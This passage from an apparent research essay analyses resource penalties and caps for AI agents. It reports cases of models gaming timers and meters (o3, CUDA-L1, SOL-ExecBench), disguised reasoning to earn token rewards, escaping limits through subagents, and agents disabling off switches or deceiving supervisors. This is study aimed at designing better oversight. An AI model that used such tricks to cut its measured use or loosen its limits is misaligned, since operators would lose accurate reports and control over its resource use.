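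Many training rewards are already bounded. The strict reward that Lamb and colleagues tested gives 1 for any success, so the stakes are the same for an important task as for a trivial one. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to work harder on the important task, even when the operator would gladly pay for the extra effort. A bounded training reward also doesn't guarantee that the finished agent's goal is bounded.

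The designer must still choose the weight of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to something dangerous. Whether a resource penalty has this problem depends on the returns to resource use. In the running example, with stakes of 100, use rises smoothly from zero as the rate falls below 100. But the agent with three plans jumps from using nothing to using twice its allowance as the rate falls past 0.5.

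### Why a bounded goal can still reward endless checking

A bound without a penalty is not enough, because the broomstick that floods the workshop already has a bounded goal. Soares (2017) writes in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that maximising expected utility makes such a goal open-ended. *Superintelligence 12*, a forum discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which would keep checking that there really are ten rather than stop.

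Arbital's *Mild optimization* states that an agent will use all the energy it can reach if, for every prospect it could bring about, there is a better one that takes one more unit of energy. A bound on utility doesn't prevent this, because a 0.9999 chance of maximum utility is still better than a 0.999 chance.

A penalty on each check prevents endless checking. Suppose success is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.0001. The agent stops checking once another check would raise its chance of success by less than one in ten thousand. The task needs a maximum value as well as a penalty, because large stakes can outweigh the penalty if the value is unbounded, and checking always remains worthwhile if it carries no penalty. The agent could still check endlessly using any resource that the meter misses.

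Current agents check more when told to try harder. Sun and colleagues found that on terminal tasks Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both ends of the effort range, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest effort to 12.3 at the highest. The extra steps weren't needed to solve these tasks, though they might have been sensible precautions for an agent that didn't know it had already succeeded. More checking also didn't always prevent mistakes. In one task, GLM-5.2's most thorough run rewrote a code repository's history and deleted something it had to preserve, while a run at lower effort passed.

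### Changing the penalty instead

A penalty can also rise faster than use. Charging x²/18 for x units leads to the same nine units at stakes of 100, because the penalty still rises by 1 per unit at that point. At stakes of 10,000 the agent uses 44 units instead of 99, and at a million it uses 207 instead of 999. Use grows much more slowly, but it still grows with the stakes. As long as the penalty for any amount is finite and more resources keep helping, high enough stakes will justify using that amount.

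The penalty would have to become infinite at B to keep resource use below B no matter how large the stakes. But then an agent uncertain of its own use would again score every policy at minus infinity.

Scaling the penalty to the task works better in theory. If the rate is always S/100, the agent uses nine units whatever the stakes, because dividing its objective by S always leaves a value of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per unit. This is another form of the bounded-utility repair. Scaling works only if the designer knows the stakes in the agent's objective. A designer who assumes stakes of 100 when they are actually 10,000 gets an agent that uses 99 units. If the agent reports the stakes itself, it can lower its penalty by understating them.

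Scaling by difficulty, as CARE-PO does with tool calls, raises a similar estimation problem. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right effort level from a task's description. Starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a failed correctness check did at least as well as always using the highest level, in every combination of model and benchmark. This method needs a trustworthy check, which many tasks lack.

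The most drastic change is to give saving resources absolute priority over the task. The agent then does nothing, because a plan that uses zero units always ranks first. If the task takes priority instead, and the agent saves resources only when two plans are equally likely to succeed, it uses everything in the running example, since one more unit always improves its chances. Strict priorities can work only if there is a point at which the task counts as done.

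### Stopping at a 90% chance

The 90% threshold in *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, by the forum user Houshalter, is such a point. In the running example, the rule gives nine units whether the stakes are 100 or a million, because the calculation doesn't use S. The rule also goes further than Arbital's threshold of 0.95 because it picks the plan that meets the threshold with the fewest resources, whereas Arbital's permits any plan above the line, however extravagant.

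The rule does not limit how much the agent uses when a task is hard. If the chance of success were x/(100+x), the agent would need 900 units to reach 90%. If the chance levelled off at 80%, the agent would never reach its stopping point, and the rule would let it run forever. A hard cap limits resource use in both cases, but it sometimes ends the work early.

The original proposal also covers only the computation used to make the plan. A plan that takes a second to think of may use many resources when someone carries it out. Houshalter suggested a further penalty on a plan's length or complexity, which would discourage elaborate plans but would not directly limit the resources a short plan uses.

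One commenter also asked how the AI could know how long a plan would take to design before designing it. Houshalter answered that it would have to predict this, much as an engineer can tell that a machine is feasible long before working out the details. That seems right, but it means the AI minimises expected computation, and a bad forecast can lead it to pursue a plan that takes a lot of computation to design.

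Another commenter pointed out that the plan that is fastest to find may not be the safest. Houshalter conceded that the method guarantees nothing, but argued that a plan a weaker intelligence could have found is less likely to be dangerous. This assumes that computation is a measure of danger, which needs its own defence. Houshalter also worried that the AI might output a copy of itself without the resource limit, since creating a subagent can be a way to finish a job with few resources.

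The proposal also includes a judge, a second AI with unlimited resources that estimates each plan's chance of success. A commenter objected that the judge might seize computing power to make its predictions more accurate. Houshalter replied that a system can predict without being an agent, and later that the judge was unnecessary because the planner could use its own estimates. But a planner that overestimates its chance of success will then stop before it reaches 90%.

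A threshold may also be unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that becoming a maximiser can be an easy way to meet a threshold. In a commenter's example, Sally needs an expected nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. If she accepts anything good enough, she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten and expect nine, which meets her target. Another commenter noted that an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance could plan to refuse the first offer. Sally's problem comes from applying the threshold to one decision at a time, and a careful design could avoid it.

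### Risk-averse agents

A gentler alternative to a bound is a utility function that flattens out. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to approximate

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets its aversion to risk. Utility can never exceed 1, so beyond a certain size a bigger prize hardly matters. The proposal's purpose is to let people pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. With an α of 0.01 per dollar, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

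The same function changes the trade-off between stakes and resources. Suppose the agent in the running example pays $1 per unit from its own wealth and receives the stakes in dollars if it succeeds. With an α of 0.01, it uses about 11 units at stakes of $100, slightly more than a risk-neutral agent, because it values the extra certainty. It uses 99 units at stakes of either $10,000 or $1 million, and no prize would make it use more. The ceiling in this example is 1/α − 1 units, so it depends heavily on α. Forethought also considers an α of 0.000001, which would raise the ceiling to 999,999 units and makes an AI almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000 but very cautious about enormous ones.

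The benefit applies only if the agent counts the stakes as its own wealth. Forethought points out that suitable payments could make a risk-averse AI act risk-neutrally with its employer's money, as bonuses do for hedge-fund traders. An AI paid that way would again use more resources on larger tasks.

It is also unclear whether training can produce the right preferences. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training on a described character could make open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations outside the training set. Forethought reports that caution learned on small bets carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical bets with astronomical stakes. The flat part of the curve matters most for bets of that size, and nobody can safely train models on real ones.

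### When the agent misjudges the stakes

An agent decides how many resources to use based on what it believes success is worth. Suppose success is worth 100, but the agent thinks it is worth 10,000. With a penalty of 1 per unit of resources, the agent uses 99 units for a 99% chance of success. Its true expected score is 99 − 99 = 0, when it could have been 81. If the agent thinks success is worth a million, it uses 999 units and its true expected score is about −899.

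An agent also scores lower when it underestimates a task's value. If it values a task worth 10,000 at only 100, it stops at nine units and scores 8,991 instead of 9,801. Unlike the loss from an overestimate, this loss can never exceed what the task is worth.

An agent can use a lot of resources even if it isn't wrong about the stakes. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to stakes of 100 and a 1% probability to stakes of a million. The expected stakes are 10,099, and the agent uses about 99 units, almost all because of the unlikely case. A vague but conceivable emergency can therefore determine how much an agent uses on an ordinary job, and so can a false statement about the stakes in a document it reads, if it takes the statement seriously. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many recent models treat choices under uncertainty as purely numerical and largely ignore their context. Such a model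 might put an inflated figure straight into its calculation.

An enforced cap limits the damage from this kind of error. With a cap of 20 units, an agent that mistakes stakes of 100 for a million uses 20 units and has a 95% chance of success, for a true score of about 75 instead of −899. But the cap does not correct the belief, and the agent's shadow price for a twenty-first unit rises in proportion to the stakes it imagines.

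## How an agent can lower its bill without using less

A resource penalty can fail even if the designer knows the stakes and sets the right rate. The penalty usually depends on a meter reading, which the agent may be able to lower without using less of the resource.

Let x be the agent's actual use, as before, and let m be the meter's reading. The penalty can refer to either:

- Actual use: V(x) − c·x
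- Measured use: V(x) − c·m

While the meter is accurate, m equals x and both objectives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the agent in the running example, with stakes of 100 and a penalty rate of 1, finds a way to make the meter record only a quarter of its use. If the penalty is based on the reading, each unit now adds only 0.25 to the agent's bill, so it uses 19 units instead of nine. Its bill falls from 9 to 4.75 even though its use has more than doubled, and its score rises from 81 to 90.25.

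If the penalty depends on actual use, slowing the meter doesn't reduce it. Using 19 units still brings a penalty of 19, so the agent scores highest by using nine. If slowing the meter takes one unit, doing so lowers the agent's score from 81 to 80. The agent may even benefit from an accurate meter, because it can then track how much it has used.

### Tampering with the penalty

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) discuss reward tampering in general in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A program calculates the observed reward from sensors or records, and an agent can tamper with the program or its inputs. It could tamper with the program by setting the penalty rate to zero, or with an input by falsifying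 the meter. In the paper's hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper in either way. In one example, an agent moves objects to a goal area on a grid. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but the agent can step on squares that switch the signs. It gets the most reward by making both signs positive and moving rocks to the goal area as well as diamonds.

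One remedy is to have the agent evaluate every plan by its current reward function. A plan to set the penalty rate to zero then gains nothing, because the current rate still applies to everything the plan would use. But such an agent may also have a reason to stop an operator from raising the rate. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. Under certain assumptions, the agent then has no reason to change the rate or to defend it.

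That doesn't protect the meter, since the current reward function still uses the meter's reading. A second remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has slowed its meter can still believe it has used 19 units when the meter reads 4.75. This is close to penalizing actual use, but it works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets evidence of what it has really used. Designers could also isolate or encrypt the reward process, though Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences.

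If an agent also plans with the readings that determine its penalty, falsifying them may leave it unable to tell when its money will run out. Giving the penalty a separate meter removes that deterrent.

### Which objective training produces

These results are about an agent that maximises the reward its designers set up, not about what a trained model ends up pursuing. If the meter was accurate in every training run, low use and low readings earned the same reward, so training did not favour one goal over the other. If the model could sometimes lower the reading without using less, training rewarded it for doing so.

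*CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to write fast programs for graphics processors and rewarded it for short measured run times. The resource was the programs' running time, not the model's own computation, but the incentive is the same. The timer measured only the processor's main stream, which is a queue of work. In early training, 82 of 250 programs moved work to other streams, producing a false overall speedup of 18 times. The developers found that better prompts could not solve this, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish.

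A model could stumble on such a trick by trial and error without understanding it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clearer case. METR, which tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program of the same kind. The program looked up the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the function that made the timer wait for work to finish. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. So o3 wrote a program that merely got a low timer reading, even though it could distinguish that from a fast program.

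o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in training. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's larger set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in another set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. If that explanation is right, an agent that can read its meter's code is more likely to tamper with the meter.

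What the model learned matters most after training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that a model which pursues a grader's approval has nothing to keep it behaving as intended when no grader is present. Likewise, a model that has learned to keep its measured usage low has no reason to economise where it believes its usage isn't measured. Penalising the tampering that designers catch might only teach the model where they check for it.

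### Moving use off the meter

An agent can also use resources the meter doesn't record, without tampering with the meter itself. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for graphics-processor programs, counted both kinds of evasion among roughly 4,000 submissions from AI agents. In 134 submissions (3.3%), the program replaced timing functions to report false times. Another 100 (2.5%) hid work on streams the timer did not record, and 67 (1.6%) saved the answer during the correctness check and replayed it while the timer ran. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at a lower precision than the task required, which may actually have saved time but made the results worse.

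The benchmark also estimates the shortest time the hardware could take for each job, and a measured time below that minimum prompts an inspection. A resource penalty could include a similar check where someone can work out the minimum resources a job needs. The check would catch an agent that reported almost no use, but not one that slightly underreported its use on an inefficient job.

Language models have also earned rewards meant to save tokens without saving many. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines models that can either answer directly or reason at length before answering. To save tokens, several training methods gave a higher reward for correct direct answers, which they recognised by how the response began. Some models learned to begin as if answering directly and then reason anyway. After the first stage of one such method, supposedly direct answers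 to a set of competition problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers with open reasoning.

Gan and colleagues responded by also limiting the length of direct answers. For each question, they had the model answer both directly and with reasoning, then set the limit at twice the average length of the final solutions in its reasoned responses. A correct direct answer within the limit received a reward of 2, a correct reasoned answer received 1, and any direct answer over the limit received −2. Disguised reasoning then stayed below 10% of direct answers on every test set. A single limit for all questions had worked less well, because a direct answer to a hard question can be longer than full reasoning about an easy one.

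An agent can also lower its measured use by leaving work for someone else to do. Some of the programs in *CUDA-L1* returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the checker compared it with the correct answer, after the timer had stopped. An agent with a token penalty could ask an employee to read a long document for it, or send its questions to another team's model. Whether this counts as evasion depends on what the operator wanted to limit. A company might be happy for its agent to use a free database, but not to take up an employee's afternoon.

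### Subagents

A subagent is an agent that another agent creates or recruits to do some of its work. *The subagent problem is really hard*, a forum post on controlling AI, explains how an AI can use a subagent to get around a limit on computer cycles. The AI uses its allowed cycles to create a second agent with the same goal and no such limit. Limits on energy have the same weakness.

Suppose the agent in the running example can use two units to build a subagent, which then uses 999 units that the penalty doesn't count. The chance of success is 99.9%, and the original agent scores 97.9 instead of 81. A hard cap of nine units on the original agent's own use would not prevent this either, because building the subagent takes only two.

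Charging an agent for the resources its subagents use requires a definition of a subagent. The post gives three unclear cases: a corporation, an employee, and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. *Tackling the subagent problem: preliminary analysis* adds that an AI can exploit any imperfect definition by building something that falls just outside it.

That second post offers a tentative definition of subagents based on how they process information. In its example, an AI about to be put to sleep leaves a robot to fetch a paperclip from behind one of a hundred doors, and someone will announce the right door once the AI is asleep. A robot that picks at random has a 1% chance of success, while one that acts on the announcement is certain to succeed, so the chance of success could serve as a scale for measuring agency. According to the post, this approach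 will probably fail without some further idea.

Building a capable subagent without a penalty may be harder than these arguments suggest if the subagent is a copy of the agent. An exact copy would have the same penalty, so it would limit its own use, although ten copies could still use ten times as much. Removing the penalty while keeping the abilities might take a new round of training, and the agent would then have to make sure that the result still shared its goal. An agent could avoid these problems by using ordinary software, which has no resource penalty, for example by starting a long search on someone else's server.

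### The street lamp

Alexander Kruel published a series of interviews about AI risk between 2011 and 2013, which Gyrodiot (2020) describes in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. In the comments on one of them, readers argued about an AI that controls a street lamp. Someone had suggested that an AI told to keep the light on a street corner constant might come to dislike the sun. A commenter with an engineer's outlook proposed a more sensible objective:

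F(light at the detector) − G(resources used)

The lighting score F is flat across an acceptable range of brightness, falls smoothly on either side, and accumulates for only five years. The penalty G rises with resource use, and each extra unit adds more than the last. The controller might still have reason to guard against being shut down early, but it would drop any precaution that added more to G than the lighting it protected was worth in F.

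Another commenter objected that the AI might try to reduce G. It could make itself more intelligent, earn money on the stock market and buy a generator, so that its thinking no longer cost anything. If the monitor was inside the AI, the AI could build a copy of itself without one.

The engineer replied that G should cover all resources directed at the goal, not just electricity drawn from the grid. Money from the stock market would then count when the AI spent it. In the running example, a penalty this broad removes the reason to build the subagent, because the penalty for its 999 units would far exceed the value of success. The engineer agreed that "directed at this goal" is hard to define for a machine, but argued that an AI able to plan such schemes must already understand causes well enough to judge what counts. The objector found this plausible, provided the AI also counted copies that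 hid their activities from it.

The engineer too readily assumes that an AI will pursue what it understands. An AI might be able to trace every resource devoted to its goal and still have an objective that refers only to its electricity meter. Similarly, in the o3 case, the model could identify what the user wanted but acted against it. Designers would still have to put the broader idea of resource use into the objective, and nobody has a precise definition of it.

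### Metering a closed system

Operators don't need to define subagents if they measure everything inside a boundary. In another forum discussion, a critic raised the subagent problem against a proposed penalty on computing power. The proposer replied that the AI would run in a sealed box with one meter for the whole box, so computing power used by anything the AI built inside would count toward its penalty, whether or not it was called a subagent.

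*RealisticTritonBench* (2026), another benchmark for graphics-processor programs, works on a similar principle. It times the whole job from a separate process that the tested program cannot reach, and the measured time includes work by any thread, stream or process. Work that a program hides on another stream either adds to the time or makes the output wrong.

This approach assumes that nothing inside the boundary can alter the meter, that the meter records every resource that matters, and that all the work happens inside. The proposer conceded that if the AI could escape from its box, control had already failed. But the AI's answer is useful only if it leaves the box, and neither the box's meter nor Houshalter's penalty counts the resources that people use to carry it out. An agent with web access is hardly in a box, because any request it sends can pass work to other systems.

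### Which routes also defeat a hard cap

| What the agent does | Effect on a penalty based on the reading | Effect on a hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies the reading | Lowers the penalty from the first unit hidden | Delays the cutoff, if the cutoff relies on that meter |
| Lowers the penalty rate | Lowers the penalty | None |
| Uses an unmetered resource | Avoids the penalty | Avoids the cap |
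| Gets others to do the work | Avoids the penalty | Avoids the cap, if their use doesn't count towards it |
| Creates a subagent outside the meter's range | Avoids the penalty on the subagent's use | Avoids the cap on the subagent's use |

Some caps don't depend on a reading. A program can't use more memory than a computer has by misreporting how much is free, and an agent can't spend more than the balance on a prepaid card by altering its own record of that balance. An agent can raise a cap by changing the operator's settings, but it has to break into the enforcement system to do so. To lower a penalty rate, it has to change how its own reward is calculated.

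An agent with plenty of a resource left has a reason to hide its use only under a penalty. If it needs nine units and has a cap of 20, it gains nothing by making the meter read five. If it is penalized for each unit on the meter, the same false reading lets it avoid the penalty on four units.

If a penalty on actual use covered everything the agent directed at its task, it could remove the reason for every kind of evasion in the table. A hard cap can't do that, because it leaves the agent's objective unchanged, and an agent that has reached its cap may still gain from another unit of the resource.

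## Whether a binding cap gives an agent reason to seek more

With a cap of nine units and stakes of 100, the agent in the running example has a 90% chance of success, and more units would still help. So it may have a reason to look for slack, which is room to use more resources than the operator meant the cap to allow.

The argument that it will do so has four premises:

- The cap binds, so its shadow price is positive.
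- The agent's objective gives no weight to the cap itself.
- The agent can see an action that would loosen the cap.
- That action costs the agent less than it gains.

If all four premises hold, an agent that maximises its objective takes the action. It doesn't have to value resources for their own sake or bear the operator ill will. The action may be harmless, such as asking for a higher cap. The operator in Avilla's guide willingly raised a cap so that an agent could finish its market report. But the premises don't make the agent prefer asking to an action that the operator would forbid.

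### When a cap binds

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. In his example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Rational systems with very different goals should therefore share a tendency to acquire resources. He expects systems to act on such tendencies "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

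Omohundro also describes how a rational system shifts resources between its parts until one more unit would add the same amount to expected utility everywhere. A cap on a single resource can upset this balance. If an agent has plenty of money but few tokens, another token may be worth far more to it than the money the token costs. The agent then has most to gain from more of the resource that the operator restricted. It can respond harmlessly by getting more out of each token, and Omohundro expects rational systems to look for such savings too.

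Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of the claim that resources help with most goals. He describes each situation an agent could enter by its available lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent can bring about with some strategy. He then considers an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values.

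If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly prefers it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can expand an agent's options in this way, but he admits that this is an idealisation, since few resources help with every possible end.

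An action that raised a cap and changed nothing else would give the agent more options without removing any, because it could still choose to use only the original amount. But real ways of loosening a cap take effort and may get the agent shut down. Tarsney accepts that one real set of options seldom contains another, since most choices close off some possibilities. Breaking a cap always rules out finishing the task without having broken it. If the agent's utility function distinguishes that outcome from finishing the task by breaking the cap, the options available after breaking it no longer include all the original ones.

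Some caps don't bind. Another unit always helps in the running example, but on real tasks performance can level off past some number of tokens. An agent whose cap is above that point gains nothing from loosening it.

To set such a cap, the operator has to know how much the agent would use in its hardest runs as well as its typical ones. Suppose an agent retries a task until it succeeds, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that its first 49 attempts all fail is 1 in 50, so a cap of 49 attempts binds in only 2% of runs, and an operator could watch many runs without seeing it bind. In those 2% of runs, the agent has achieved nothing when it reaches the cap, and its next attempt would still have a 1 in 51 chance of working.

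### Agents that value staying within limits

The premise that the agent's objective ignores the cap is easier to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between a resource being useful for an agent's goals and the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that cares about both its task and its limits might leave a binding cap alone.

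Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objection is weaker against slack-seeking, because using a few dollars' worth of extra computing is more like padding an expenses claim than robbing a bank, and people with ordinary scruples sometimes pad their expenses. He accepts that AI agents may well be misaligned to some degree, and an agent that gave its cap slightly too little weight might still exceed it.

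*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model that we can use to work out how much the agent would have to care. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and its resources determine which actions it can take.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and can extract resources there without any lasting loss. If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then extend the result to an agent that does care about the region. It still takes the resources if they are worth more elsewhere than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

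This applies to a cap if we treat the cap as one region and the task as another. Let W be the value the agent places on leaving the cap intact. In the running example, with a cap of nine, free unlimited use would raise the task's value from 0.9·S to S, a gain of S/10. The agent therefore leaves the cap alone only if W is at least S/10. A W of 50 is enough for stakes up to 500, but stakes of a million would require a W of 100,000. A fixed value on compliance works like a one-off penalty for breaking the cap, and large enough stakes outweigh it.

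Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment. Tarsney adds that their rules about regions and resources limit how far the model applies to agents in general. The S/10 threshold does not depend on those rules, but it assumes that the agent weighs respecting the cap against doing the task.

An agent could instead treat the cap as a rule that no gain can outweigh. It would then leave the cap alone however much it stood to gain, provided the rule covered every way of loosening it. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered an AI with a built-in revulsion at changing its own code. He predicted that it would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve and find another act with the same effect as changing its code.

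That prediction is plausible for an agent that is averse to one narrow type of act but otherwise has every reason to want the result. It is less plausible for an agent that cares about the purpose of its cap, because that agent would have a reason to avoid any act that defeated the purpose. Thorstad argues that language models understand human instructions well enough to be less prone to exploiting badly specified goals. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up its research. But a model's answer about a hypothetical case may not predict its behaviour, and in METR's tests, o3 acted against intentions that it could identify correctly.

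This weakens one of the main attractions of a hard cap, which is that it should work whatever the agent values. If the agent can loosen its cap using only the resources the cap allows, only its own objective keeps it from doing so.

### Whether the agent can loosen the cap

However high the stakes, an agent can act on a positive shadow price only if it knows of a way to loosen the cap or get the resource elsewhere. An operator could keep the cap secret, which would prevent the agent from planning to loosen it but also from planning its work around it.

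A cap that holds one agent may fail against a more capable one. Omohundro argued in his talk that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. He meant barriers to self-improvement, but the reasoning applies equally to a cap on resources. The operator therefore has to reassess the cap with each new model, and past compliance may only mean that earlier models could not find a way around it.

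### How much the agent has to gain

Whether loosening a limit is worthwhile depends on what the agent would gain. Suppose two agents in the running example, one with a penalty rate of 1 and the other with a cap of 9, could each get free, unlimited use of the resource.

The penalised agent normally uses √S − 1 units. Its expected value from the task is S − √S and its penalty is √S − 1, so its score is S − 2√S + 1. Free unlimited use would bring its score arbitrarily close to S, so it stands to gain 2√S − 1. The capped agent normally scores 0.9·S, so it stands to gain S/10.

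| Stakes (S) | Penalised agent's gain from free unlimited use | Capped agent's gain from free unlimited use | Penalised agent's saving per unit hidden | Capped agent's shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 380 | about 38 | 38 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

At stakes of 100, both agents use nine units. Unlimited use would add 10 to the value of either agent's task, and the penalised agent would also avoid its penalty of 9, so it has almost twice as much to gain. When the stakes exceed about 380, the capped agent has more to gain, and at a million it has 50 times as much.

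But the two limits are equally strict only at stakes of 100. At stakes of a million, the penalised agent already uses 999 units and has a 99.9% chance of success, so it has little left to gain. An agent with a cap of 999 could use the same amount, but would gain only 1,000 by evading its limit, while the penalised agent would gain 1,999. Whenever a penalty and a cap lead to the same use, the penalised agent has more to gain from evasion because it also avoids the penalty. A fixed penalty gives less reason for evasion at high stakes only because it restricts the agent less.

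The crossing point depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each unit halves the chance of failure, nine units leave a 1 in 512 chance of failure. The capped agent then gains more than the penalised one only when the stakes are above about 7,000. Even at stakes of a million, it gains about 1,950, far less than the 100,000 in the running example. A cap therefore gives an agent much less reason to seek slack if the agent can get nearly all of the task's value within the cap.

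An agent may be able to evade its limit only slightly, so the gain from small evasions matters too. Each unit that the penalised agent hides lowers its penalty by 1, whatever the stakes. A small increase in the cap gains the capped agent S/100 per unit, which grows in proportion to the stakes. The first extra units are worth the most, and raising the cap from nine to 19 would give the capped agent half of what it could gain from unlimited use.

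The agent then has to weigh these gains against the losses from evasion. If loosening either limit subtracts a fixed 1,000 from the agent's objective, the capped agent would still loosen its limit whenever the stakes exceed 10,000, and the penalised agent would do so whenever they exceed about 250,000.

A risk of losing the whole task is a better deterrent at high stakes, because the agent's potential loss grows with the stakes. Suppose the operator ends the task if it catches the agent evading its limit, and the agent then gains nothing. The capped agent evades only if the chance of being caught is below 10%, whatever the stakes. The penalised agent's threshold falls from 19% at stakes of 100 to about 0.2% at stakes of a million. The operator can therefore deter the capped agent without knowing the stakes, but needs to catch at least one attempt in ten.

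### Whether training teaches an agent to resist its limits

These calculations assume an agent that takes the cap into account when it plans. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that some reinforcement learning methods produce agents that do not. They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary decision process with one addition:

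P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent follows policy π. Without outside interference, it equals the probability that the policy gives to the action. A supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor can make the two differ. A hard cap can do the same, because once the budget runs out, the action that happens is "stop", whatever the policy selects.

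Langlois and Everitt identify two ways an agent might learn to resist such changes. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards situations where the changes restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch beforehand. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive chooses a policy that avoids triggering them, for instance by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it.

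The incentives that arise depend on what the training method optimises. Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward. They treat everything between policy and reward as a black box, so they favour any policy that earns more reward by getting round a restriction. Both incentives can therefore arise under evolution strategies.

Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It looks for estimates that satisfy

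Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without outside changes. The agent learns to act as though nobody will intervene, and neither incentive arises.

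Another method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. When someone modifies the agent's actions, this could be either the action the policy selects or the one actually taken. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa and show that it ignores outside changes, as Q-learning does. The second version, Empirical Sarsa, accounts for future interventions but ignores any change to its current action, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

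They proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if every action occurs infinitely often in every state. The proof for Virtual Sarsa also assumes that its policy eventually settles on the actions with the highest estimates. Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if it has a solution, but they constructed a case in which it has none.

One experiment let an agent choose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

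Two further tasks used small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but most of its moves after that were random.

| Training method | Behaviour in the simulation task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters reality, and the supervisor aborts the task | No | Yes |
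| Virtual Sarsa | Enters reality, and the supervisor aborts the task | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

In the simulation task, each method reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. In the off-switch task, individual Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between strategies late in training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Evolution strategies earned the most reward in the simulation task by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable in that task despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious.

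The whisky results show the drawback of ignoring outside changes. An agent that doesn't learn to protect its off switch from its operator also doesn't learn to protect itself from damage. Similarly, an agent that ignored its cap would have no reason to loosen it, but it would also plan as though it could continue forever.

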